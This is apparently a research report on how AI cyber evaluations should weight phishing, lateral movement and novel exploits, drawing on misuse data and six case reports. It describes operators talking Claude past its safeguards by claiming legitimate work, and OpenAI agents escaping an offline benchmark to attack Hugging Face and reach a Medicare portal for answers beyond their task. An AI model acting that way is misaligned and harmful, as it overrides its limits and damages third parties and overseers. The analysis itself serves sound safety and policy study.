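The most important finding for evaluations is which techniques went with a high score. Credential stuffing and spearphishing (phishing aimed at a particular person) were about equally common among the highest-risk and lowest-risk accounts. But the highest-risk accounts were three to five times as likely as the whole group to use the model for several kinds of hands-on work inside a network: logging in to other machines remotely, using valid accounts, extracting stored passwords, packing up data to steal, and planting web shells (small programs that let an attacker control a web server). The 54 accounts that used the model for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, about 10 points above the rest.

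These records are evidence against scoring models by simply adding up mundane techniques. The number of techniques an account used had a correlation of only 0.27 with its risk score, which means it explains about 7% of the variation. The number also differed little between beginners and experts. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. The group behind the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, the only account holder with the maximum risk score of 100, used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many. An evaluator who gave a model one point for each mundane technique, such as writing a phishing email or a credential-stuffing script, would probably give almost every recent model a similar total.

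A test that only counts exploits would be no better at detecting the hands-on skills. Attackers sometimes use an exploit to plant a web shell or reach stored passwords, but none of the five techniques needs a *new* one, and most of this work is mundane by any definition. The study therefore suggests that critics should be more selective about which mundane methods they want tested, not that evaluations should favor exploits over mundane methods. It also suggests that AISI's simulated company network, where a model has to steal credentials and use them to get further in, tests these skills better than a set of phishing emails.

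However, a technique can do a great deal of harm without distinguishing one attacker from another. In the attack on the machine-parts company, the bottleneck was probably the phone call to the clerk. If attackers at every level of risk used AI to make such calls, the calls would be useless for telling them apart, but a model that made the calls twice as persuasive would still produce many more victims. The study shows that commodity techniques are a poor way to rank attackers, but AI could still add a lot of harm through them.

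The scoring method itself also makes high scores likely for techniques such as lateral movement. It awards up to 30 points for actual or potential impact, and someone already moving around a company's network has an obvious victim, while someone drafting a phishing email may not have sent it yet. Guru and colleagues also describe lateral movement, credential extraction and web shells as carrying the highest risk weight per user in their scoring.

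One check for circularity was to remove technical skill from the score. The top six accounts stayed in the same order and the full ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.96), so Claude's grading of skill isn't driving the results. This check doesn't test the impact points, which are the more likely problem. A better check would use something outside the score, such as whether investigators later tied the account's owner to a confirmed breach.

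Some of the comparisons are also based on very few accounts. Fewer than 12 of the 832 accounts used the model for remote services such as SSH, a standard way to log in to another machine. Moving two or three of them between groups could considerably change a ratio of "three to five times". The lateral movement result is more reliable because it is based on 54 accounts.

### Verizon's search for rare techniques

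Verizon used Anthropic's data to examine whether attackers use AI for rare techniques or common ones. MITRE keeps a list of known malware and hacking tools, with the techniques each one uses. Verizon counted how many of these programs used each technique the banned accounts had asked about, and treated a technique as rare if at most one program used it.

Verizon found that attackers seldom used AI models for rare techniques. Fewer than 2.5% of malware observations involved one, and for the median observation, Verizon found 55 existing examples that performed the same function. Common requests were for routine tasks such as disguising files and removing evidence. The rare techniques included malware that loads before the operating system starts. The median account sought help with 15 techniques, and some sought help with as many as 40 or 50.

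Critics can fairly cite Verizon's finding as evidence that attackers mostly use AI to do familiar things faster, but it provides almost no evidence about novel exploits. ATT&CK lists novel and copied exploits under the same entry, so Verizon's results would have been much the same if a hundred of the banned accounts had used Claude to write zero-day exploits for web servers. Verizon notes that "rare" here means uncommon within the ATT&CK catalogue, and that its measure can't detect techniques the catalogue lacks.

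Its breakdown of initial access is more relevant. Verizon looked at 837 observations in which attackers sought AI help with getting into a system, and compared them with its own breach data:

| Way in | Share of AI-assisted observations | Share of breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 44% | 16% |
| Exploiting flaws | 32% | 31% |

Phishing makes up a far larger share of attackers' requests to AI models than of the ways breaches start. Its share of breaches has barely changed in several years, even though Verizon's previous report found that AI-written text in malicious emails had doubled. Verizon suspects that AI isn't making phishing against organisations more successful. AI may help inexperienced groups write decent English without making them better at breaking in.

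Phishing's steady share of breaches fits Lukošiūtė and Swanda's earlier argument that fluent text was never the main obstacle for phishers. But the number of phishing breaches could have grown while their share stayed the same. If AI increased every kind of attack by half, phishing would still account for 16% of breaches. Verizon's data also exclude scams against private individuals, where AI-written messages may work better.

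The 32% for exploitation gives some support to the current tests, since it shows that many attackers want this kind of help. Verizon finds the figure concerning because exploitation is also rising in its breach data. But the category is too broad to show how much help attackers wanted with *novel* exploits. It could include looking for an unknown flaw, writing an exploit for a known one, or translating an old attack tool into another programming language. Because the observations use ATT&CK's categories, some may even involve misconfigurations.

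### Google's and OpenAI's reports

Google and OpenAI publish reports on misuse too, but these consist mainly of selected cases, without percentages to compare with Anthropic's.

Google has the wider view of the two because it also sees what happens to victims. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* combined activity on Google's own model, Gemini, with Mandiant's investigations and other research, and described attackers moving from early experiments with AI to "industrial-scale" use. It also included the zero-day exploit that Google believes a criminal developed with AI to bypass a second login check. Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks* adds that the criminal had planned to use the exploit against many victims at once, and that Google may have prevented this by finding it first. Groups linked to China and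 North Korea were also using AI to research software flaws, in some cases by giving it specialised collections of past vulnerabilities.

ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a case from Google's September report in which attackers' AI agents broke into a cloud resource, then planned, built and ran a campaign to collect login credentials in bulk, all in less than six hours. Stealing credentials is ordinary cybercrime, but doing it at that speed is new. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group was reporting that attackers increasingly use frameworks of several AI agents working autonomously.

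Google's reports support both sides. They show that at least one criminal has probably used AI to obtain a novel exploit, which is evidence that exploit tests measure something attackers would do. They also show AI making a mundane attack much faster, an ability that a developer testing only exploits would not have measured.

OpenAI's best-known statement on the subject supports the critics' view. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) concluded that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and don't gain new offensive abilities from OpenAI's models. The company had by then disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scam and propaganda networks. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes one case in which Russian-speaking criminals wanted help with remote-control malware, programs that steal credentials, and ways to avoid detection. Much the same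 requests dominate Anthropic's data.

But OpenAI made that statement 11 months before it rated Astra Critical, and a company has an interest in saying that its products gave criminals nothing new. Its more recent reports add little evidence about hacking. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, are about scams, covert propaganda and the targeting of individuals. June's report, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covers only propaganda. So does October's, judging by Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). Hackers presumably still use ChatGPT, but OpenAI chooses which cases to write about, so the absence of intrusions from these three reports is weak evidence about how many there were.

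CSIS reviewed several companies' findings in 2026 and reached a view close to OpenAI's older one. It cites the security firm CrowdStrike's figure of an 89% increase from 2024 to 2025 in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries", but says that most of these attacks used existing methods and that AI was not yet producing zero-day exploits at scale. The 89% is hard to interpret, because once an established gang starts using a chatbot, all its attacks might count towards the figure, whether or not the chatbot made any difference to them.

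CSIS also reports that CrowdStrike thinks groups with moderate resources gain the most from AI, because they know enough to spot a model's mistakes but have lacked the staff to work at scale. This fits Anthropic's observation that more low-skill and mid-skill users are trying live operations. If CrowdStrike is right, tests of a model working alone will miss much of the added harm.

### Who and what the records miss

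Anthropic's study includes only attackers who chose Claude, were caught and left enough evidence for the team to analyse. Each of these conditions probably makes some techniques more likely to be recorded than others.

Malware that steals passwords and switches off antivirus software may be prominent in the records partly because it is easy to recognise. Requests for help with deception or exploit research are easier to pass off as legitimate. A request for an email from IT support that asks staff to confirm their passwords could come from a criminal or from a company that wants to train its employees, and professional security testers make the same exploit research requests as attackers. Some deception may also leave no trace at Anthropic, because a criminal who phones an accounts clerk may need a voice service more than a coding agent.

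OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may also use different models at different points in an operation. Someone could find a flaw with one company's model and write the phishing email with another's, and each company would have a record of only part of the attack. The companies would have to share their records to link the two parts.

Downloadable models leave a bigger gap in these records, because someone who runs one on their own hardware leaves no record with any developer. OpenAI reports that China's online influence operations favour Chinese models run locally, and hackers have the same reasons to run models locally. One downloadable model, Kimi K3, has already completed AISI's 32-step intrusion once. Skilled attackers are the most likely to take the precaution of running a model themselves. Anthropic found that technical skill correlated only weakly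 (0.28) with the rest of the risk score, but its sample may contain few people who are both highly skilled and careful. If those people are also the most dangerous, the true correlation is stronger than the measured one.

The 69% includes every account that asked for malware, whether or not the malware worked or anyone used it. The study also doesn't compare what these people did with what they could have done without Claude. Dozens of existing programs already did what most of them wanted, so many could presumably have copied or bought something similar, and the model mainly saved them time. The time saved could still lead to more attacks. Estimating the added harm would require knowing the percentage increase in incidents, but these records only show where attackers hoped AI would help.

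The data also predate Mythos. The last accounts in the study date from March 2026, when attackers were using models that wrote exploits poorly by today's standards, as Opus 4.6 did in the Firefox test. People tend to stop asking a tool for things it can't do, so the mix of requests partly reflects what those models were good at. An attacker with access to something like Astra might ask for exploits much more often.

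## Case reports: how AI-assisted intrusions began

Misuse records show what attackers ask a model for, but rarely whether the model's help got them into a system. To learn that, we need reports on specific intrusions, and six from 2025 and 2026 are detailed enough to compare.

| Case | Who ran the AI | Way in | New flaw? | What the AI did | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage, September 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group | A flaw in the target's systems, in the published example | Not disclosed | 80% to 90% of the hands-on work | Data stolen from a handful of about 30 targets |
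| FortiGate devices, January–February 2026 | Russian-speaking criminals | Weak passwords on exposed management pages | None seen | Wrote tools and attack plans | More than 600 devices, several organisations' full password databases |
| AI-built zero-day, reported May 2026 | Criminals | A valid password plus a bypass of the second login check | Yes | Helped find the flaw and write the exploit | None known |
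| Medicare statistics portal, June 2026 | OpenAI, for a health research task | A public reporting page, with no login | Not disclosed | Everything | Non-public files accessed |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI, for a test | Leaked user credentials and flaws in dataset processing | Yes, at least in getting out of the test | Everything | Private code, credentials and some internal data taken |
| Anthropic's business systems, reported October 2026 | Cathedral, a security start-up | Flaws in third-party business software | Not disclosed | Found the way in | Salaries, job offers and internal messages seen |

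We don't know whether the flaws in three of the six cases were new. Novel exploits played a part in between two and five of the six cases, depending on how many of those three involved new flaws.

Spies or criminals intended the attacks in the first three cases. In the Medicare and Hugging Face cases, nobody intended an attack, and OpenAI's agents went beyond their task. Cathedral attacked on purpose but then told the victim.

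### Spies and criminals

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the main account of GTG-1002, a group that used Claude Code against technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its operators got past Claude's training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms.

In Anthropic's example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning the target, finding a flaw, and writing and testing an exploit. A human operator then spent two to ten minutes reading the results and approving the attack. Once inside a network, Claude collected credentials, tried them on other systems and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

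Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone already knew of the flaw. If the flaw was in software the victim had written itself, Claude's exploit was novel in the strict sense, though it may have been far easier to write than an exploit for a fully updated browser.

The group relied on free tools that professional security testers use, such as network scanners and password crackers, and wrote code mainly to connect them to Claude. Anthropic concludes that attackers' abilities increasingly come from "orchestration of commodity resources rather than technical innovation". Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic doesn't explain why most of the roughly 30 attacks failed, which would have been the best evidence of what limited the attackers.

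The FortiGate case is much clearer. FortiGate devices are firewalls that can also give staff remote access to a network. According to *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a report by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, the attackers got into more than 600 of them in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. AWS did not see them exploit any flaw in the devices. The owners had left the management pages open to the internet, with weak or reused passwords and no second login check.

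These attackers were bad at using exploits. They tried several exploits for known flaws, but according to their own notes, these failed repeatedly because the victim had patched the software, closed the necessary port or used a version without the flaw. They couldn't adapt an exploit or work out why one had failed, and when a network was well defended they moved on to an easier one. They still stole complete password databases from several organisations. They also targeted backup servers, which criminals often do before running ransomware, though AWS doesn't report that they ran any.

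No exploit test would have predicted this campaign, but it is less clear how much AI contributed. Ordinary scripts have scanned the internet and guessed passwords for years, so the attackers could perhaps have got into most of the 600 devices without AI. AI probably made more difference afterwards, when it wrote programs to decode the stolen device settings and sort the networks behind them. In one case, the attackers gave a model a full map of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to reach the machines they couldn't get into. AWS thinks a campaign of this size would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team. If that's right, much of the uplift was in the work after the break-in, which is tested by AISI's simulated company network but not by ExploitBench.

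The zero-day from May 2026 is the strongest argument for testing novel exploits, but it doesn't support the way developers test them. Google Threat Intelligence Group traces the flaw to a logic error. The programmers had written an exception into the second login check that defeated its purpose. Ordinary scanning tools look for crashes and badly handled input, so they tend to miss errors like this. A language model can work out what the programmer intended and notice that the code does something else. A model could therefore do poorly on developers' tests of memory errors and still find this flaw.

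SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own errors probably interfered with their use of the exploit. This fits Saxe's argument that an attack takes much more than an exploit.

Google Threat Intelligence Group also describes a North Korean group, APT45, that sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Google's analysts think the group could not practically manage so many exploits without AI. Verizon suspected that attackers can maintain only a limited number of exploits, and at least one group seems to be using AI to get around that limit, though Google's analysts don't connect the work to a particular break-in.

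Two cases reported in less detail began with methods that needed no new flaw. An attacker whom Anthropic identified in June 2025 started from compromised VPNs, with people still directing the work. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real*, relaying findings from the security company Sysdig, describes a May 2026 intrusion in which someone used a catalogued flaw to break into an internet-facing data-analysis server. An AI agent then took cloud credentials from the server and used them to reach and copy a database, all in under an hour.

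### Agents that went beyond their task

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to ExploitGym, the benchmark they were taking. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied them with software packages. They then used login credentials that Hugging Face users had left in public, along with flaws in how Hugging Face processes datasets, to run their own code on the company's machines.

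After that, the models mostly acted as a human intruder would, collecting credentials from each system and using them to reach the next. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that they tampered with public models or datasets. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

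The incident would be hard to classify in a breach database because the two companies' accounts of it start differently. Hugging Face's account starts with a malicious dataset, which an analyst would record as exploitation. According to OpenAI, the agents had found working user credentials first. On 19 July, on OpenAI's own infrastructure, agents also adapted a public exploit for a recently disclosed flaw. The agents' activity that month included novel exploits, an exploit for a known flaw and leaked passwords.

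*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports Hugging Face's finding that most of the agents' some 17,600 actions failed, but that together they opened a path. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents coordinated with one another.

Difficult tasks seem to have driven much of this. Tasks that no model had solved made up 22% of OpenAI's version of ExploitGym, but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join in the longer they worked.

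An unreleased research model did most of the damage. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Sol played a smaller part. One of its agents repeated an exploit the research model had already used, and another used a credential that other agents had shared. Sol scored low on Sandbox Bench, which measures what a model can break into by itself. In a group, a weaker model needs only to copy what a stronger one has worked out, so a low score is a less reliable guide to what it might do.

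The comparison is suggestive at best, because OpenAI trained the research model for other abilities too and doesn't say how much each model would have done alone. Both models also ran without the safeguards in the customer versions. OpenAI found afterwards that its ordinary ChatGPT setup could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the benchmark. That is reassuring about accidents, but it isn't evidence of what happens when a user wants an attack.

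Three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website. It was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed public and non-public files. The best account of how it got in is second-hand. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays an email in which OpenAI said the agent made the server run instructions sent through its public reporting page, without a private account or password.

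That description fits a new flaw in the agency's own code, an old, unpatched flaw in a product, or a page configured to accept too much. The same agent may also have reached three other government systems. Bot Mutiny counts all four as reached, while Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, describes the other three only as potentially compromised.

Three Anthropic models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model) also reached real organisations by accident, during tests at Irregular. The instructions described a simulated environment without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The security company Sophos reports that in one incident, a software package ended up on a public registry and reached 15 systems. Securonix's *Episode II* argues that simple, familiar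 weaknesses were enough for these incidents.

OpenAI's agents needed a novel exploit to get out of their test, but Anthropic's models didn't, because the testers had left a way out by mistake. Tests of whether a model can escape therefore need to cover both novel exploits and openings left by mistake.

### Cathedral

Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report, places the flaws in outside programs for administration and sales. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, also describes vulnerabilities in business software. "Vulnerabilities" could mean anything from a new flaw to a known one that a supplier had failed to fix.

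The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Anthropic says Cathedral saw limited internal information and exaggerated its significance for national security. Cathedral, as a security start-up, has an incentive to make the break-in sound alarming, and Anthropic, as the victim, to make it sound minor. Neither disputes that the agents got in through other companies' software. This route is hard to include in a test because a realistic version would need the victim's suppliers too.

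Anthropic also says that it detected some of the activity through its monitoring before Cathedral reported it, and that it blocked the access the same day. If so, the agents were better at getting in than at staying hidden, which is consistent with Irregular's evasion scores. A company without that monitoring might have had the intruders in its systems for months.

### What decided the outcome

The FortiGate campaign succeeded because the victims' devices were weakly configured. The attackers used almost no exploit skill, and a second login check would have kept them out of most of the devices.

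The Hugging Face intrusion required more of everything than the other cases did. Without the previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's package service, the agents in the July test would probably have stayed offline. The leaked credentials may have mattered less, since anyone can open a Hugging Face account and publish a dataset. Once the agents were inside, how far they could go depended on the credentials they found and the permissions attached to them. Better exploit skills would have been little use against a machine that held no passwords and had no access to other systems.

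Persistence can make up for a lot of missing skill. In a hypothetical case where each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of opening a way in, someone who gives up after 100 attempts gets in about 10% of the time, while a group of agents that makes 10,000 attempts is almost certain to get in. Good configuration can still push the chance per attempt close to zero, and a security team can end the attack long before attempt 10,000.

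Working with stolen credentials inside a network is more common in these cases than any single method of breaking in. It was central to GTG-1002, FortiGate, Hugging Face and the Sysdig case. Anthropic's study of banned accounts also found that this kind of hands-on work distinguished the highest-risk users. The case reports and the study therefore point to the same skill, though they aren't fully independent because both include GTG-1002.

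None of the reported entry methods depended on a browser exploit. The new flaws were in a login check and in server software, which fits Google's count of zero-days.

The timing of these cases supports the developers' emphasis on novel exploits. GTG-1002 and the FortiGate attackers used models from before Mythos Preview, and the FortiGate group failed whenever it needed a better exploit. Both cases with a confirmed new flaw came later. Two cases don't establish a trend, but a group like the FortiGate attackers with a model like Astra might not have had to move on when it met a patched server.

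If we count victims instead of cases, nearly all of them had a password problem. The FortiGate campaign alone involved more than 600 devices, far more than the number of confirmed victims in the other five cases combined, although some organisations owned several of the devices.

### Which intrusions become public

An intrusion appears on a list like this only if somebody notices it, recognises that AI was involved and decides to publish. AWS knows so much about the FortiGate campaign because the attackers left their plans, source code and victims' data on a publicly readable server. Attackers who make such mistakes are easier to document and probably also worse at writing exploits, so the list may make AI-assisted attackers look less skilled than they are.

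Recognising AI use can also depend on the attacker's clumsiness. Google's analysts inferred it from the zero-day's code, which had a textbook layout, many explanatory comments and a severity score the model had made up. AWS relied on similar signs. Code may pass for a human's work if the attacker removes the comments, and attackers who can write good exploits are more likely to do this.

Newsworthiness has the opposite effect, because routine phishing is unlikely to get a long report. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each presented their case as the first of its kind. If a criminal used a chatbot to prepare a scam call to an accounts clerk, the clerk and her employer would probably never find out. None of the six cases began with deception, although phishing made up 44% of Verizon's observations of attackers seeking AI help to get in. However, only three of the cases involve spies or criminals.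 Even if 44% of AI-assisted intrusions began with phishing, a random sample of three would include no phishing about 18% of the time.

Accidents are easier to document than crimes because the developer has its own agents' logs. Even so, Hugging Face was the first to discover the intrusion into its systems, and it published its account without knowing whose agents were responsible. It had recorded more than 17,000 events, which it analysed with a downloadable model, GLM-5.2, after commercial models refused to process the attack code. A small manufacturer would have had much less to publish.

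The Medicare case was discovered only because of the Hugging Face one. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI found it in mid-August while reviewing earlier activity, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. The email went to a public inbox, and the agency took another five days to notify the country's cyber intelligence service. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays and worries in the government's emails and texts.

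None of these accounts gives a figure for the victims' losses, so the cases can't provide the loss per incident needed to estimate added harm. The gaps about new flaws may be deliberate. A company has good reason not to describe a new flaw until the vendor has fixed it, and a victim may be embarrassed to admit that it had failed to patch an old one.

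## How tests and thresholds could be reweighted

Evaluators could identify which steps of an attack cost attackers the most, then test how much a model lowers those costs. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out this method in 2025. They compare it to measuring inflation, because evaluators would track the cost of a basket of typical attacks the way statisticians track the price of a basket of typical goods.

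### Google DeepMind's basket of attacks

To choose attacks for the basket, the team analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with incident data from Google's threat analysts and Mandiant. They picked seven types of attack that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a service with traffic), interception of communications, SQL injection, cross-site scripting (planting malicious code in a web page) and zero-day attacks.

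To find bottlenecks, the team then asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate what a typical Google expert, working without AI, would need to repeat 13 famous attacks, including WannaCry and the Equifax breach. The team converted working days into money and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
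|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

Suppose an attack costs $100,000, split in these proportions. A model that halves the cost of weaponisation saves the attacker $18,000, while one that makes exploitation free saves only $10,000.

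The 10% figure probably understates the cost of exploits, which makes it weaker evidence for the critics than it looks. Attackers build their malicious code during the weaponisation stage, so much of the work of writing a new exploit would fall there. The team also chose famous disasters for their impact, and the costs of attacking a small manufacturer could be split quite differently.

The team used 50 private challenges from Pattern Labs (now Irregular), covering exploitation, evasion and simulated networks. Google DeepMind (2025) described the result as covering every phase of an attack, which is true, but it leaves out some methods. Although the basket includes phishing, the techniques tested for the delivery stage are ones like cross-site scripting and interception, and none involves persuading a person.

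The last step is a "cost differential score", which should reflect how much time a model saves, how often it succeeds, how little skill its user needs and how easily it can repeat the task on other targets. Rodriguez and colleagues reported success rates and a chart of the stages where costs might fall, but they didn't publish a single score like this.

In their early test, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges with a limit of 30 commands on each. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at staying hidden and 6% of attempts at exploitation. By September 2026, Astra had a perfect score on Irregular's exploitation tasks and about 50% on evasion. The tasks were different, but exploitation had clearly gone from the weaker skill to the stronger one. An evaluator who had moved effort from exploitation to evasion in 2025, because models seemed so bad at exploits, would have been focusing on the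 wrong skill when models got better at them. Evaluators would have to repeat the bottleneck analysis often for the method to work.

It is unclear whether Google still uses the method to decide if a model has crossed its threshold. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses AI companies' documents, quotes the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which places the model above Google's cyber alert threshold but below its critical level, like Gemini 3 Pro. Google could have reached that result with or without a cost score.

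### Turning scores into expected harm

A cheaper attack does more harm only if attackers use it, so other researchers have tried to estimate harm directly. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (March 2025) reported that no cyber benchmark yet linked particular scores to concrete threats, such as a model that runs a ransomware attack by itself. Murray and colleagues then built such links for their nine scenarios.

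The scenario that uses human experts covers ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert looks at a benchmark task and imagines that attackers have a model that can solve it and every easier task. The expert then estimates quantities such as the chance that these attackers get into a company, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence in that range. The experts discuss their answers and revise them. A computer then repeatedly draws random values from the ranges and multiplies them to produce a spread of possible yearly damage.

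This is a lot of work. One scenario needs 50 estimates from each expert, and only nine of the 43 experts the team approached took part. Some answers were also odd, such as one expert's figure for attackers *with* AI, which was a third of the starting figure without it. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower.

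The choice of benchmarks is a bigger weakness for this question. The team found no suitable benchmark for social engineering, so it used scores on hacking tasks instead. The largest increase in its results at the time, for phishing by amateurs, is therefore based on tests that contain no phishing. One of the two benchmarks, Cybench, also leaves little room to measure further progress, since the best models solve about 93% of it.

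*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a workshop paper, suggests using estimates like these to inform thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* recommends a similar approach using a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that analysts update as evidence arrives. Its worked example splits phishing into parts such as how realistic the messages are, how targets are chosen, how automated the attackers' infrastructure is, and what defences they face. Evaluators who want to include deception could at least use these parts to decide what to measure.

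The most direct published answer to the question of weights comes from Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, divide that sum among ten attack paths, and estimate what a model like Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it. With some of the paths combined, their figures are:

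| Path | Harm without AI | Extra attempts from AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | $80bn | 20% | 12% | $19.2bn |
| Common malware | $40bn | 15% | 12% | $7.2bn |
| Business email compromise | $85bn | 15% | 20% | $15bn |
| Ransomware against small companies | $55bn | 10% | 30% | $8.25bn |
| Ransomware and data theft at larger companies | $150bn | 10% | 60% | $18bn |
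| Zero-day chains against hardened organisations | $25bn | 5% | 1% | $0.06bn |
| Supply chains, infrastructure, national-scale attacks | $65bn | 2–5% | 0.1–1% | $0.19bn |

The first four rows make up 73% of the $67.9 billion total, and zero-day chains make up about 0.1%. If these figures were accurate, the critics would be right that AI cyber evaluations give too much weight to novel exploits.

But Anterola and colleagues assumed these figures to illustrate their method, and they describe the dominance of common crime as a modelling choice, not a finding. The result for zero-day chains depends heavily on the assumed success rate. Such attacks normally succeed 20% of the time in their model, but they give the extra attempts a 1% success rate because they assume AI would attract less skilled people who mostly fail. If the extra attempts succeeded at the normal rate, a 77% increase in attempts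 would add as much harm as phishing does. A 300% increase, as in the earlier example of an invented country, would add $75 billion, more than everything else in the table combined.

A model that never completes The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated intrusion, still adds an estimated $49.9 billion in harm. Mythos Preview, which completed it in six of ten runs, adds $67.9 billion. The $18 billion difference comes entirely from attacks on larger companies, because Anterola and colleagues assume that better models are no more useful for phishing. Common crime therefore contributes nothing to the difference, though it accounts for nearly three-quarters of the harm. A developer deciding about its next model cares mostly about the difference, so on these assumptions it would learn more from simulated networks than from tests of phishing or novel exploits.

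These estimates are very uncertain. The $500 billion starting point could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every other figure rises or falls with it. Anterola and colleagues also leave out what AI does for defenders. If defensive AI prevented 75% of the added common crime, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

### Rescoring Irregular's three skills

Changing the weights alone can change how far one model leads another. On Irregular's short tasks, Astra beat Sol by 15 percentage points on exploitation, 6 on network attack simulation and 1 on evasion. Astra's lead in a weighted average of these scores could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 15 points, depending on the weights. Irregular doesn't combine the scores, so this range is only an illustration.

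With 70% of the weight on exploitation and 15% on each of the other two, Astra leads by 11.6 points (0.7 × 15 + 0.15 × 6 + 0.15 × 1). With equal weights it leads by 7.3, and with 70% on evasion by 3.9. Changing only the weights can make the same results look like a big step or a small one.

An average also lets a strength in one skill make up for a weakness in another, which isn't always possible in a real attack. If an attacker has to succeed at all three, it makes more sense to multiply the rates. That gives 52% for Astra (1 × 1 × 0.52) and 41% for Sol (0.94 × 0.85 × 0.51). Further progress on exploitation could not raise Astra's 52%, while perfect evasion would nearly double it. Multiplying emphasizes the remaining bottleneck without anyone having to choose weights.

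The bottleneck depends on the victim. An attacker doesn't need to evade detection at a company with no monitoring, and without that step the figures become 100% for Astra and 80% for Sol.

It would be wrong to take the weights from breach statistics, for example by giving exploitation 31% because that is its share in Verizon's data. Verizon classifies breaches by how attackers first got in, which doesn't match Irregular's three categories of skills. Evasion is not a way of getting in, network attack simulation mostly covers what attackers do once inside, and no category corresponds to a stolen password or a deceptive phone call.

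Multiplying the rates also assumes that success at each step is independent of success at the others, which is doubtful. A company that monitors its network closely probably also installs patches quickly, so targets that are hard at one step tend to be hard at others. A noisy exploit may also set off an alarm that ends the attack. Depending on how Sol's successes overlap, its true rate for all three steps could be anywhere from 30% to 51%. Astra's stays at 52% because it never fails at two of the steps. Astra's lead could therefore be between 1 and 22 points.

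Anterola and colleagues multiplied estimated success rates for the stages of an attack on a company network and got 8.4%, but Mythos Preview had completed 60% of its runs on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates such a network. They leave this sevenfold gap as an open question. It may partly reflect the fact that the stage estimates came from a ransomware scenario, while the simulated network has no defenders. Where a cyber range exists, the measured completion rate on it is better evidence than a product of separate scores.

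### Thresholds for attacks on ordinary targets

The phone-scam model could do enormous damage without breaking into anything well defended, and a threshold that referred to scale and cost could cover it. Some companies' thresholds already include parts of this. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, G42, an AI company, refers to powerful automated attacks on "unsecured or secured targets", so attacks on poorly defended victims count too. Another developer, Magic, includes a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert to find zero-days or break critical infrastructure. Meta's fraud threshold requires whole scams to become much cheaper than similar services on the black market.

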